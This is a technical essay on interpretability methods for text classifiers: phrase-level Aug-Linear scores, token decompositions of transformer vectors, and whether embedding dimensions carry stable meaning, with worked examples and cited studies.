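Aug-Linear's scores belong to phrases, while people often want to know about words. In the invented dictionary, "good" has an entry of its own and is also part of "not good". There are several ways to work out how much "good" contributed to the score of −1.5:

| | not | good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the single-word entries | −0.5 | +2 | +1.5 |
| Also split "not good" equally | −2 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
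| Delete the word and see how the score changes | −3.5 | −1 | −4.5 |

The contribution of "good" is +2, +0.5 or −1, depending on the method. The first method leaves out the phrase's −3 and the third counts it twice, so only the second method's contributions add up to the score. Those contributions are also the words' Shapley values, with an empty text as the baseline. All three methods use the same exact dictionary, so its exactness can't be used to decide which method is right.

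Real texts have much more overlap. If the dictionary contains phrases of one to three words, a word in the middle of a text belongs to six phrases: the word itself, two bigrams and three trigrams. A 50-word review contains 147 phrases. A strongly positive word may raise the score through several of the phrases that contain it, so its own entry can understate its influence.

The overlap can also make a single entry misleading. In the SST2 model, Singh and colleagues found that "not" and "bad" both have negative scores, while "not bad" has a positive one. They reasonably present this as evidence that the model has learned an interaction. However, a text that contains "not bad" gets all three scores, so the phrase raises the prediction only if the positive score is larger than the two negative ones combined.

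Singh and colleagues compare Aug-Linear with LIME and SHAP on the phrase "not very good". LIME and SHAP give one score per word, so they must divide the effects of interactions among the words. Aug-Linear scores each subphrase, which keeps the interactions visible. This helps readers see how the words combine, but they have to read six scores for three words, and getting one score per word would still require dividing up the interactions.

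### Agreement with human ratings

Singh and colleagues checked whether the scores make sense by comparing them with people's ratings of the same phrases. They used an Aug-Linear model fitted to single words and bigrams from SST2, with an accuracy of 84%. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the phrases in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

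| | Aug-Linear | Bag of n-grams |
|---|---|---|
| Words and bigrams | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Trigrams | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The trigram result is more striking because Aug-Linear was fitted without trigrams, while the bag of n-grams was fitted to them directly. Aug-Linear still gave sensible scores to phrases such as "not very amusing".

However, the test is not fully independent of the training data, because the SST2 training file appears to include labelled phrases as well as sentences. The file has 67,349 examples, whereas *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) counts 6,920 sentence labels for the two-class task and 76,961 labels when phrases are included. Yet Singh and colleagues describe the human ratings as separate from the sentence labels used for training, and *GLUE* (2018), a collection of language tests that includes SST2, also states that the dataset uses only sentence-level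 labels.

The training examples include short phrases with their own labels. Among the first hundred rows shown on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, are "cold movie" (negative), "heroes" (positive) and the trigram "the greatest musicians" (positive). According to Hugging Face's *Stanford Sentiment Treebank v2*, three people rated each phrase in the collection that SST2 comes from. The training labels for phrases are almost certainly simplified versions of those ratings, so for many phrases the model was trained on a rougher form of the same ratings that Singh and colleagues later used to test it.

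The paper's count of rare phrases fits this explanation. Only 13% of the trigrams in SST2 occur just once, compared with 93% in the Rotten Tomatoes data, although both datasets draw on the same collection of film-review sentences. We would expect this gap if SST2 repeats many sentences in pieces.

The comparison with the bag of n-grams is still informative because both methods used the same training texts. But the trigram result is weaker evidence that Aug-Linear can score new phrases, because although the fit included no trigrams, many of them probably appeared in the labeled texts used to fine-tune BERT.

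Phrase labels may also have helped BERT with the interactions that make the scores look convincing. *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification* (2019) compared a BERT model trained on labelled phrases with one trained only on whole sentences. The phrase-trained model did much better on difficult sentences with negation or with words that strengthen or weaken a sentiment, but worse on irony. A dataset without phrase labels would therefore give a cleaner test of Aug-Linear.

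Even a clean test would measure plausibility, which is how reasonable an explanation looks to people, rather than faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes the way the model makes predictions. For example, one of the positive training examples in SST2 is "it's robert duvall!". If the model learned a large positive score for "robert duvall" from examples like this, people who consider a name neutral would find the score implausible, but it would be faithful. An auditor would especially want to see such a score, yet a method that hid it would agree better with human ratings.

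Plausibility also doesn't show what process produced the labels. SST2 is a favourable case because the model predicts people's judgements, so agreement with their phrase ratings is some evidence about what they respond to. But someone judging a whole sentence doesn't necessarily add up separate judgements of its phrases. For other outcomes, such as a film's ticket sales, people's phrase ratings are only indirectly relevant.

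### Predicting brain activity

Singh and colleagues also applied Aug-Linear to a case with no human ratings for comparison. A volunteer listened to hours of autobiographical stories in an fMRI scanner, which tracks activity in small blocks of the brain called voxels. The researchers fitted a model for each of 95,556 voxels, using the words heard shortly before each scan to predict the voxel's response. They tested the models on a story not in the training data.

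Singh and colleagues found that Aug-Linear predicted the responses better than BERT. The average correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.062 for Aug-Linear with ten-word phrases and 0.053 for BERT with 20 words of text. For the best-predicted 1% of voxels, the figures were 0.586 and 0.524. An older model based on static word vectors reached 0.529 for those voxels, so BERT was not a very demanding comparison there.

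The voxel that Aug-Linear predicted best had a correlation of 0.76. Its highest-scoring phrases included "are you sure" and "wow I never", which Singh and colleagues interpret as questioning and disbelief.

They also show two voxels for which Aug-Linear did worse than Aug-Tree, a decision tree that checks whether certain phrases occur in the text. Both voxels seemed to respond to someone speaking, but only when a word such as "me" or "you" occurred together with "says". An additive model can't represent this if the two words are too far apart to share a phrase. If neither word should raise the prediction by itself, both scores have to be zero, so their sum is zero too. Aug-Tree can check for one word and then the other. But its correlations for these voxels were only about 0.35, so the interaction is a plausible reading of the trees that hasn't been established as a fact about the brain.

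Singh and colleagues suggested forming hypotheses from high-scoring phrases and testing them with new scans. Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) did this in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, using a different linear model, fitted to a language model's internal vectors for the stories. They ran a large catalogue of short phrases through the model for each voxel, and a language model summarised the highest-scoring phrases in a few words, such as "food preparation". They then generated stories with a paragraph on each theme, which volunteers read in the scanner.

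Of 51 voxels in three people, 41 responded more strongly to their own paragraph than to the others. The average increase was about 0.2 standard deviations, and Antonello and colleagues estimated that the maximum to expect was usually between 0.4 and 0.7. This is much better evidence about the brain than a list of sensible-looking phrases, because they chose the themes in advance and then measured the effect.

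Even for voxels that didn't respond, the paragraphs generally matched their themes and raised the linear models' predictions. Antonello and colleagues therefore concluded that the phrases correctly showed what the models responded to, and that the problem was mostly that the models were wrong about the brain. The models for all the chosen voxels predicted held-out recordings well, so accurate prediction didn't rule out this problem. A better sign of success was whether linear models built from two different language models ranked the phrases in a similar order.

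An explanation can remain uncertain even after a successful test. One voxel's proposed theme was birthdays, but Antonello and colleagues doubt that part of the brain is devoted to them. The voxel may respond to social gatherings more generally, and a paragraph about a birthday party would activate it either way.

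## Token scores when vectors already depend on context

Aug-Linear gives each phrase a fixed score by embedding it separately from the text around it. Most current encoders process the whole text together and then average the token vectors. A linear predictor's score still splits exactly over the tokens, but each token's vector depends on the other tokens, so the same word can get a different score in a different text.

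### What a position's score contains

Write hₜ for the vector that the language model computes at position t in a text of n tokens. The score is then

z = b + w·h₁/n + w·h₂/n + … + w·hₙ/n

This is the same split as for static vectors.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that update every position's vector in a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds a weighted sum of information from other positions to each position's vector. A feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. After a single layer, the vector at "good" in "not good" can contain information from "not". Researchers call this context mixing. According to *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), attention weights alone are a poor measure of context mixing because the other parts of a layer also affect how much information gets through.

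In BERT, the vector at a position can depend on the text before and after it. In models that generate text from left to right, it depends only on the text up to that position, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains. If "not" comes before "good" in such a model, only the vector for "good" can contain information from the other word.

Suppose a left-to-right model processes "not good", and a linear predictor with no intercept scores the sum of the two token vectors. Suppose also that "good" scores +4 alone, but in "not good" its position scores −3 and the position of "not" scores 0. Reading these as word scores would wrongly suggest that "good" is a negative word and that "not" had no effect.

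Real models behave similarly. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a direction in the internal vectors of GPT-2, an early left-to-right model, that separates positive words from negative ones. They looked at 27 negated words, such as "doubt" in "Don't doubt it". Between the first and tenth layers, 78% to 100% of these words switched between the positive and negative sides, depending on how the researchers computed the direction.

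Vectors can also carry sentiment at tokens that have none of their own. When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction from a model's vectors at every position, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy on film reviews. It lost 36% when they removed the direction only at commas. A comma could therefore have one of the highest position scores in a review. But how much punctuation matters depends on the model. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) found that in GPT-2's later layers, the vectors at full stops and question marks were enough for the model to answer a question, even with almost all the others set to zero. In Gemma and DeepSeek, this worked only in a few layers.

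Even the vector for "the" can contain information about the sentence around it. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) used probes on single tokens to identify which of four patterns a sentence followed. Their accuracy was about chance (25%) at the first layer but above 90% from the second layer on, even for determiners.

The vector at a position still depends heavily on the word there. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) found that in models like BERT, well below half of what each attention step produces at a position comes from other positions. But small shares add up over many layers. As a rough illustration, if each of 12 layers replaced 20% of a vector with information from elsewhere, only 7% of the original would remain. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found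 that tokens mix heavily but remain largely identifiable from the vectors at their positions, though less so in later layers. A position's score therefore partly reflects its own word, but the split doesn't show how much.

In principle, the vector at one position can contain all the information in the text before it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different texts almost surely produce different vectors at the last position of a standard left-to-right transformer. They also found no two texts with the same vector in billions of comparisons on six models. A linear predictor may still be unable to use that information, for instance because the differences between vectors are tiny.

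### One vector for the whole prompt

Some researchers skip the averaging and use only the last position's vector. In the Bank of England working paper *Improving text classification*, Buckmann and Hill (2025) do this with Llama 2 7B, a language model that can run on an ordinary computer when compressed. They put each text into a prompt that ends with a question, such as whether a sentence of financial news is positive, negative or neutral. They then fit a logistic regression with a ridge penalty to the 4,096-dimensional vectors from which the model would predict the next token.

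They tested this on 17 classification tasks, including film reviews, spam, statements by central banks and irony in tweets. For comparison, they asked Llama 2 and GPT-4 the same questions without giving them any examples.

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, answering directly | 62% |
| GPT-4, answering directly | 77% |
| Logistic regression, 10 labelled examples | 69% |
| Logistic regression, 100 labelled examples | 80% |
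| Logistic regression, 400 labelled examples | 83% |

The regression's average lead over GPT-4 at 100 examples comes from large wins on a few tasks. It disappears without the two largest wins, which were on spotting clickbait and classifying attitudes to atheism. GPT-4 was still ahead on 11 of the 17 tasks, mostly by three points or less. With more examples, the regression eventually beat GPT-4 on all but four tasks. Buckmann and Hill ran the comparison in late 2023, and today's large models are far stronger than GPT-4. The comparison with Llama 2's own answers remains more relevant, because it shows that the model's vector contained a lot of useful information that its answers didn't reflect.

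Splitting the score by token position is useless here because the predictor uses only the vector of the prompt's last token, so that token gets the whole score. In the financial news task, that token is an opening bracket.

Buckmann and Hill therefore explain predictions by deleting one word at a time, rerunning the language model on the shortened text, and measuring how much the predictor's score changes. These changes need not add up to the score. For this analysis, they also reduced the vectors to ten dimensions, which lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

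To check the explanations, Buckmann and Hill marked the positive and negative words in 30 sentences of financial news. The rank correlation between the first researcher's marks and the deletion scores was only 0.31. It rose to 0.66 when they deleted whole grammatical units instead of single words, which suggests that broken sentences caused part of the disagreement. But they don't rely much on the higher figure, because some of the shortened sentences no longer made sense or stayed on topic and were hard to label.

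The explanations were fairly stable: predictors fitted to different small training sets gave the important words similar scores. This is useful, but all those predictors shared the same language model, so any error from deleting words would also recur across them.

### Tracing a vector back to the input words

A more ambitious approach splits each position's vector into parts that come from the individual input words. If this works, multiplying each part by w gives a word score that includes what the word contributed at other positions.

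A transformer is not linear, because some of the factors it applies to its vectors depend on the text. These include the attention weights, the measure of size or spread by which normalisation steps divide each vector, and the amount by which activation functions in the feed-forward networks scale each number. Several methods run the model once, record these factors for that text and then treat them as constants. Only addition and multiplication by constants remain, so the output splits exactly into a sum of parts.

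For example, the square of 3 is 3 × 3. If we hold one 3 constant and replace the other with x, we get the linear function 3x. It gives the correct answer, 9, when x is 3, but 12 instead of 16 when x is 4.

In *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, Oh and Schuler (2023) keep a separate vector at each position for every input token, plus one for the constants that the network adds. They pass these vectors through each layer using the attention weights and normalisation factors from the original run. They also replace each activation function with its tangent line at the input it received in that run. After the last layer, the separate vectors at each position add up exactly to the model's final vector there.

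Oh and Schuler used this to study how a small language model predicts the next word. To measure a context word's importance, they subtracted its part from the final scores and noted how far the predicted word's log-probability fell. Across 162,882 predicted words, the best guide to a context word's importance was how often it occurs with the predicted word, as with "wedding" and "groom". Grammatical links between the two words came next, and whether they referred to the same thing added very little.

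They describe the probability after subtraction as the one given "the context without" the word, and consider it an advantage that they don't have to run the model again. But the model computed the attention weights, normalisation factors and slopes with the word present. These would all be different if the word were missing, so the method doesn't give the probability that the model would assign to the shortened text.

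*Logit Prisms* (Nguyễn, 2024) also holds the attention weights, normalisation factors and activations constant, and splits the score of a possible next word among layers, input tokens and single neurons. For "The capital city of France is", the model Gemma 2B predicted "Paris". Much of the score for "Paris" came from the token "France", through one attention component in the fifteenth layer. Nguyễn then applied the linear map from that pathway to the vectors of eight other countries, and it gave their capitals high scores too.

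This is evidence that part of a decomposition can carry over to other inputs. But Nguyễn tested only one pathway, with its constants still fixed, and didn't check whether the constants would stay the same in a prompt about Vietnam.

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) gives the most precise version. It holds the gates, attention weights and normalisation factors constant and computes one matrix per input token. Multiplying each token's static vector by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the model's final vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, including for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3. The network's ordinary derivative, which lets these quantities vary, does not reproduce the output.

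Golden calls the result "pointwise" linear because it holds only for the exact text that produced it, so every new text needs new matrices. Golden considers this less of a problem for language models than it might seem, because real inputs are words and there is little need to explore the space between them. But replacing a word also changes the input, so the matrices for a review can't be used to predict how the model would respond to an edited version. Some of their content seems to transfer to other texts, though. In a few pilot examples, Golden used matrices computed from "The Golden Gate" to steer unrelated sentences towards the bridge.

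These methods all give exact splits, but the splits can differ in how much they credit to each word, because there are different ways of holding an activation constant. For example, Swish, the activation function in Qwen 3, multiplies a number by its sigmoid. If the input is 2, made up of +3 from "good" and −1 from "not", the output is 1.76. One can replace the curve with its tangent line, as Oh and Schuler do, or treat the sigmoid as a fixed multiplier, as Golden does.

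| | good | not | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent line | +3.27 | −1.09 | −0.42 | 1.76 |
| Fixed multiplier | +2.64 | −0.88 | 0 | 1.76 |

Both rows are exact, but neither shows what would happen without "good". The input would then be −1 and the output −0.27, a fall of 2.03. (For ReLU, a simpler activation function that sets negative numbers to zero, the two methods agree.)

Holding factors constant also hides any influence a word has by changing those factors. In the invented "not good" example, suppose that attention copies −1 from "not" to the position of "good", and that "not" also changes a gate so that the network multiplies the +4 from "good" by −0.5. The position then scores −2 − 1 = −3, as before.

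| | not | good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split by position | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Split by input word, gate held constant | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Delete the word and run the model again | −7 | −3 | −10 |

The split by input word correctly moves the copied −1 from "good" to "not". But it still makes "good" look negative, because it treats the gate's value as fixed. Deleting "not" would restore the gate and raise the score from −3 to +4, a change seven times as large as the part the split assigns to "not". Negation is a natural source of this kind of effect, since its role is to change the meaning of another word.

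### Applying the output head to each position

*NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2024) returns to scoring positions and needs much less computation. A language model fine-tuned for classification usually predicts by applying a small network, the output head, to the final vector of one special token or the last token. NormXLogit applies the same head to the final vector of every token and takes the score for the predicted class. It then multiplies this score by the length of the token's static input vector, because rarer and more informative words tend to have longer vectors.

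If a model averages its vectors and applies a linear head, the head's score for each position, divided by n, is an exact part of the prediction. Here the prediction uses only one position's vector, so the scores don't add up to the prediction. Abbasi and colleagues argue that the scores are still informative because each final vector largely keeps the identity of its own word.

They tested this by removing or masking the highest-scoring tokens and measuring how much the probability of the predicted class fell. A larger fall means the method found more influential tokens. The table gives the average fall for film reviews in SST2.

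| | BERT | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.245 | 0.256 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.367 | 0.220 |
| Output head alone | 0.364 | 0.341 |
| NormXLogit | 0.423 | 0.341 |
| DecompX | 0.574 | not applicable |

NormXLogit clearly does better than chance. It also beats integrated gradients on Llama 2, but this is weak evidence of its quality because integrated gradients did worse there than a random order. Multiplying by vector length improved the result in eight of 12 combinations of model and dataset and worsened it in three.

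DecompX traces each input word's share through the layers, much as Oh and Schuler do, but was built for models like BERT. It did better than NormXLogit on all three classification datasets where Abbasi and colleagues could run both. NormXLogit did better on a fourth task, rating how similar two sentences are, but DecompX had to run without a classification head there. Tracing, where it is practical, therefore seems to find the words that matter for a classification better than position scores do.

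Abbasi and colleagues also used sentences in which grammar determines which word should decide the answer. In "The sister of doctors writes", for example, the verb is "writes" and not "write" because of "sister". In almost every layer, NormXLogit gave these deciding words more weight than the rival methods did. But the output head's score for the word "plural" identified them even better, although the model did not have to predict "plural". The vector at "sister" evidently contains information about grammatical number but, as with a probe, a high score doesn't show that the model used it.

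## Why a single embedding dimension may have no fixed meaning

Readers can find the word behind a token contribution in the text, but a dimension contribution belongs to a numbered axis. In the invented example, dimension 1 adds 2 points to the score of "slow but charming" and dimension 2 subtracts 1. These dimensions may not stand for anything, because other axes can describe the same vectors equally well.

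### Turning the axes

A basis is the set of axes used to measure a vector's coordinates. Suppose we rotate both axes of the example by 45 degrees and leave the token vectors where they are. The average vector, (1, 1), lies along the first new axis, so its new coordinates are about (1.41, 0). The weights change from (2, −1) to about (0.71, −2.12) when measured along the new axes. The score is 1.41 × 0.71 + 0 × (−2.12) = 1, as before.

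| | New dimension 1 | New dimension 2 | Token contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| but | +1/6 | −1/2 | −1/3 |
| charming | +5/6 | +3/2 | +7/3 |
| Dimension contribution | +1 | 0 | 1 |

The turn leaves the token contributions unchanged but changes the dimension contributions from +2 and −1 to +1 and 0. Depending on the angle, the first dimension's contribution can be anything from −1.08 to +2.08. Centring doesn't solve the problem, because the turn also changes the centred contributions, from +1 and +1 to −0.25 and +2.25.

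The general proof takes one line. Multiply every text vector by an invertible matrix C (one whose effect another matrix, C⁻¹, can undo), and multiply the weights by the transpose of C⁻¹, written C⁻ᵀ. The new score is

b + (C⁻ᵀw)·(Cx) = b + wᵀC⁻¹Cx = b + w·x

so every prediction stays the same. The same cancellation works with a single token's vector in place of x, which is why the token contributions don't change either. For a rotation, C⁻ᵀ equals C, so the weights simply turn with the vectors. With other invertible matrices there is even more freedom: in the example, a suitable C could give dimension 1 any contribution at all.

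We therefore can't tell from the predictions which basis is right. If some axes are special, that must come from how the embedding model produced its vectors or how the weights were fitted.

### Refitting with ridge or lasso

The proof converts the old weights to the new axes. In practice, someone with rotated vectors would fit a new predictor, and whether its predictions match the old ones depends on the penalty used in fitting.

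With a ridge penalty, a linear model makes the same predictions when it is refitted to rotated embeddings. Ng (2004) proves this for logistic regression in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*. Ridge penalises the squared length of the weight vector w, which rotation doesn't change. In the example, the penalty is 2² + 1² = 5 before the rotation and 0.71² + 2.12² ≈ 5 after it. Every candidate predictor for the original vectors therefore has a rotated counterpart with the same fit and the same penalty, so the counterpart of the best predictor is the best one for the rotated vectors.

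The lasso penalty does change with rotation. It is 3 on the original axes, 2.83 after the rotation, and 2.24 if one axis points along w. Lasso favours predictors that use few axes, and which predictors those are depends on the choice of axes, so a rotation generally changes the predictions as well as the contributions.

Scaling each coordinate separately also breaks the equivalence, even with ridge. Suppose that across many reviews, dimension 1 has a standard deviation of 2, dimension 2 has a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Standardising halves dimension 1 and leaves dimension 2 unchanged. After a 45-degree rotation, both dimensions have a standard deviation of 1.58, so standardising shrinks them equally. The ridge penalty then affects directions differently in the two cases, so the fitted predictors differ.

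Ng also compares ridge and lasso in a simulation with 1,000 inputs, only one of which mattered, and 100 training examples. Lasso's error stayed very low, while ridge's approached 50%, the rate for guessing. Ng proves that any method unaffected by rotation, such as ridge, can need a number of examples that grows in proportion to the number of inputs, whereas the number lasso needs grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Lasso has this advantage because it depends on the given axes, which makes sense for word counts, where a single word may be enough to determine the answer. With an embedding, the few dimensions lasso selects may reflect the choice of axes more than the texts.

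Aug-Linear uses a ridge penalty, so rotating BERT's phrase vectors and refitting the model without rescaling would leave every entry in its phrase dictionary the same, even though the 768 products that add up to each entry would change.

### What word2vec and GloVe leave open

The training objectives of the best-known static embeddings don't determine the axes. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) shows this for word2vec, GloVe (which learns from counts of how often words occur together) and latent semantic analysis (an older method that compresses a table of word counts).

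All three methods learn two matrices: V, which contains a vector for each word, and U, which contains a vector for each context. The objective measures how well the product UV matches the data, and U and V don't enter it in any other way. Replacing V with CV and U with UC⁻¹ gives

(UC⁻¹)(CV) = UV

so the fit is exactly as good for any invertible C. With 300 dimensions, C has 90,000 numbers that the training text does nothing to determine. Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable, because different parameter values fit every possible dataset equally well.

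This freedom includes stretching individual dimensions, which, unlike rotation, can change the angles between words that people commonly use to measure similarity. Carrington and colleagues stretched each dimension of a word2vec embedding by a separate factor, choosing the factors to match human similarity ratings for a standard list of word pairs. The rank correlation with the ratings rose from 0.70 to 0.80, although the stretched vectors were an equally good solution to word2vec's original problem. This shows that even the similarities between words depend partly on which solution training happened to reach. It doesn't show that the new embedding is better in general, because they tuned the factors on the same pairs.

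Adding constraints can remove this freedom. An earlier proposal was to penalise large vectors, much as ridge regression does. In *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings*, Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025) prove that this isn't enough for the skip-gram version of word2vec, because rotating the embeddings still changes neither the fit nor the penalty. To demonstrate this, they sampled many two-dimensional embeddings of ten words, compatible with 20,000 simulated word pairs. One word's positions formed a ring around the origin, so its average position was zero.

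Yrjänäinen and colleagues solve this by fixing as many context vectors as there are dimensions, at values chosen in advance. These vectors must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. They prove that the restricted model can still fit any data as well as before, and that only one set of vectors now gives each fit. With this restriction, the ring became a compact cloud.

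This makes coordinates comparable between runs but doesn't show what they mean. In the experiments, the fixed values came from an earlier fit, whose axes were arbitrary. If the first context vector were instead fixed at (1, 0, 0, …), the second at (0, 1, 0, …) and so on, a word's first coordinate would be the model's log-odds that its pairing with the first chosen context word was observed in the text rather than drawn at random. That meaning would be clear, but it would come entirely from the choice of context words.

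### Testing dimensions for meaning

An axis could still be meaningful even if the training objective does not determine it, so researchers have also examined the dimensions of trained embeddings. In a word intrusion test, people see the highest-scoring words on one dimension mixed with one low-scoring word, and try to pick out the intruder. This is easy if the dimension has a recognisable theme. Such tests are labour-intensive because people have to judge every dimension separately.

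Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017) developed an automatic alternative in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*. They sorted 6,559 words into 110 categories, such as jobs, cars and cooking. On each dimension of a 300-dimensional GloVe embedding, they measured how much the distribution of values for each category's words differed from the distribution for the rest of the vocabulary.

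Their examples show that a category's high average on a dimension means little unless it is compared with the average for the whole vocabulary. Words for jobs average 0.38 on dimension 221 and 0.44 on dimension 57, while the whole vocabulary averages 0.37 and −0.05, so only dimension 57 distinguishes jobs from other words. A category can also differ from the vocabulary in spread rather than average. Car words average −0.08 on dimension 133, close to the vocabulary's −0.04, but their standard deviation is 0.15, compared with 0.35 for the vocabulary. A linear predictor can use only differences in average, because it multiplies the coordinate by a single weight.

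Şenel and colleagues found that the categories were spread broadly and unevenly over the dimensions. They also cite an earlier result that, by one measure, rotating an embedding only redistributes its total interpretability among the dimensions. That measure is based on how words cluster around the axes, not on human judgement, so there may still be a rotation that people would find easier to understand.

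### Dropping most of the dimensions

Classifiers that use recent text embeddings often perform almost as well when most of the dimensions are missing. We might expect a larger drop in performance if each dimension had its own meaning.

Takeshita et al. (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, tested six encoders on 26 tasks and found that removing up to half of the dimensions at random had little effect on performance. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, fitted logistic regressions to only the first few dimensions of each embedding, for five tasks that included film reviews and toxic comments. Two encoders built from large language models, gte-Qwen2 (3,584 dimensions) and SFR-Embedding-2 (4,096), did almost as well with eight dimensions as with all of them. With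 only two, gte-Qwen2 scored 76.3, slightly above the 75.7 that the smaller encoder E5-large scored with all 1,024.

Choosing dimensions at random instead of taking the first few gave similar results, so the signal wasn't concentrated at the start of the vector. But the results depend on the encoder and the task. E5-large performed steadily worse with fewer dimensions. The two large encoders also receive an instruction describing the classification task, which may spread the information needed for the task across much of the vector.

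Fine-tuning has a similar effect. In *Few Dimensions are Enough*, Fukuhata and Kano (2025) fine-tuned BERT on eight language tasks, using the vector of its classification token. They set all but two or three of the vector's 768 dimensions to zero, chose the best combinations on validation data and measured accuracy on test data.

| Accuracy (%) | All 768 dimensions | Best pair found | Best of 75 random triples |
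|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 94.8 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Whether two questions are duplicates (QQP) | 90.1 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| Whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) | 88.7 | 87.9 | 87.7 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 83.2 | 75.1 | 71.2 |

There are about 75 million possible triples, so a sample of 75 would be unlikely to include a good one unless good ones were common. So many small sets of dimensions must carry nearly the same information on the first three tasks, though MNLI clearly requires more dimensions.

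Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026), in *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, compressed embeddings by using fewer dimensions and storing each number less precisely. One method they tested deliberately discards the original axes. It keeps the directions along which the texts vary most, then rotates those at random. With this method, gte-Qwen2 retained 99.5% of its classification score in at most 0.01% of the original storage, or about 11 bits per text. But at the same size, it kept at most 5.9% of its score for retrieving relevant documents.

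The main lesson for contribution scores is that, because of redundancy, a dimension with a large contribution may be one that a refitted predictor could easily do without. When hundreds of dimensions carry overlapping information, fitting divides the weight among them, and different penalties divide it differently. Lasso, for instance, may give weight to one dimension and none to its near-copies. The dropping experiments don't prove that the axes are arbitrary, because the results would be the same if hundreds of dimensions each recorded favourable sentiment.

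### Why some axes may be special

Several steps in training a neural network treat each coordinate separately. The most widely discussed is the optimiser, which adjusts the network's parameters. Adam, a very common optimiser, keeps running averages for each parameter and uses them to set that parameter's step size. Rotating the axes would change the steps, so Adam can favour the axes it works on even when the objective doesn't.

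One apparent result is outlier dimensions, a few coordinates with much larger values than the rest. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) tested this explanation with OrthoAdam, a modified optimiser that computes the running averages in a rotated basis, and the outliers almost disappeared. *S2D* (2026) reviews further evidence, including a study in which rotating the basis removed the outliers without hurting performance, and concludes that the outliers' extreme size is mostly a side effect of optimisation.

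Models can nevertheless depend on these dimensions. *BERT Busters* (2021) found a few of them in six models of the BERT family, and disabling them seriously disrupted performance, although this changed less than 0.0001% of the parameters. The same happened in four other models, including GPT-2, but the damage varied. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes research linking the size of a token's outlier values to how often the token appeared in training. A dominant dimension may therefore have a fairly stable meaning, such as word frequency, that has little to do with what the linear model predicts. If its value is large in every text, its raw contribution will also be large in every text, and centring will remove most of that contribution.

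Matryoshka training treats some dimensions differently from others by optimising the first part of each vector to work as a shorter embedding. *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) compared the first dimensions of three models trained this way with the same number taken from a shuffled order and from the end. The first dimensions were better at placing texts near others of the same category. The order of the dimensions therefore has some meaning, but training may still not fix what each one means. If the shortest embedding has 64 dimensions and training compares texts only by the angles between their embeddings, rotating those 64 dimensions among themselves does not change the objective.

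De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether ordinary training favours particular axes, in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They gave 627 sentences to 12 language models and matched each dimension of one model with the most strongly correlated dimension of another. They then measured the correlation on sentences they hadn't used for matching, and repeated the procedure after rotating one model's axes at random.

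The average correlation between models was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with randomly rotated ones. The original axes did better in all 12 pairs of models, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. They also matched human brain recordings and linguistic features better. But an optimised rotation did better still, so de Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical". Over nine-tenths of the agreement between models remained after a random rotation, so that part can't come from the choice of axes.

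Other experiments show that a model's performance depends little on particular axes. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained small models similar to GPT-2. After lining up two models by the directions they use for predicting words, Oskin found that their internal concepts lay at about 90 degrees to each other, as unrelated directions would. Inserting a fixed rotation partway through the network didn't hurt the models that trained successfully, and 25 runs with 13 different rotations reached the same quality. Models could also adopt a basis that Oskin drew at random before training. Together with de Varda and colleagues' result, this suggests that language modelling doesn't require any particular axes, but that ordinary training slightly favours some.

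### Reading concepts from signs

Nalagatla's *Bag of Dims* makes a much stronger case for the original axes, arguing that each dimension's sign carries content and its size carries confidence. The method takes 50 example tokens from a category, such as animals, and runs each token in the vocabulary individually through a language model. It then finds the dimensions whose signs best separate the examples from the other tokens. A new token's score is the share of those dimensions on which it has the expected sign.

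Nalagatla tested 175 categories on four language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, measuring AUC, the probability that a random member of the category scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the average AUC was between 0.975 and 0.993. On Qwen 3.5-4B, a trained probe improved on the signs by only 0.018.

The signs also affected what the models did. Reversing a category's signs near the end of the network, without changing the sizes of the numbers, lowered the scores of that category's words by 5 to 24 points. Reversing the signs of the same number of random dimensions, or of another category's dimensions excluding the shared ones, had almost no effect.

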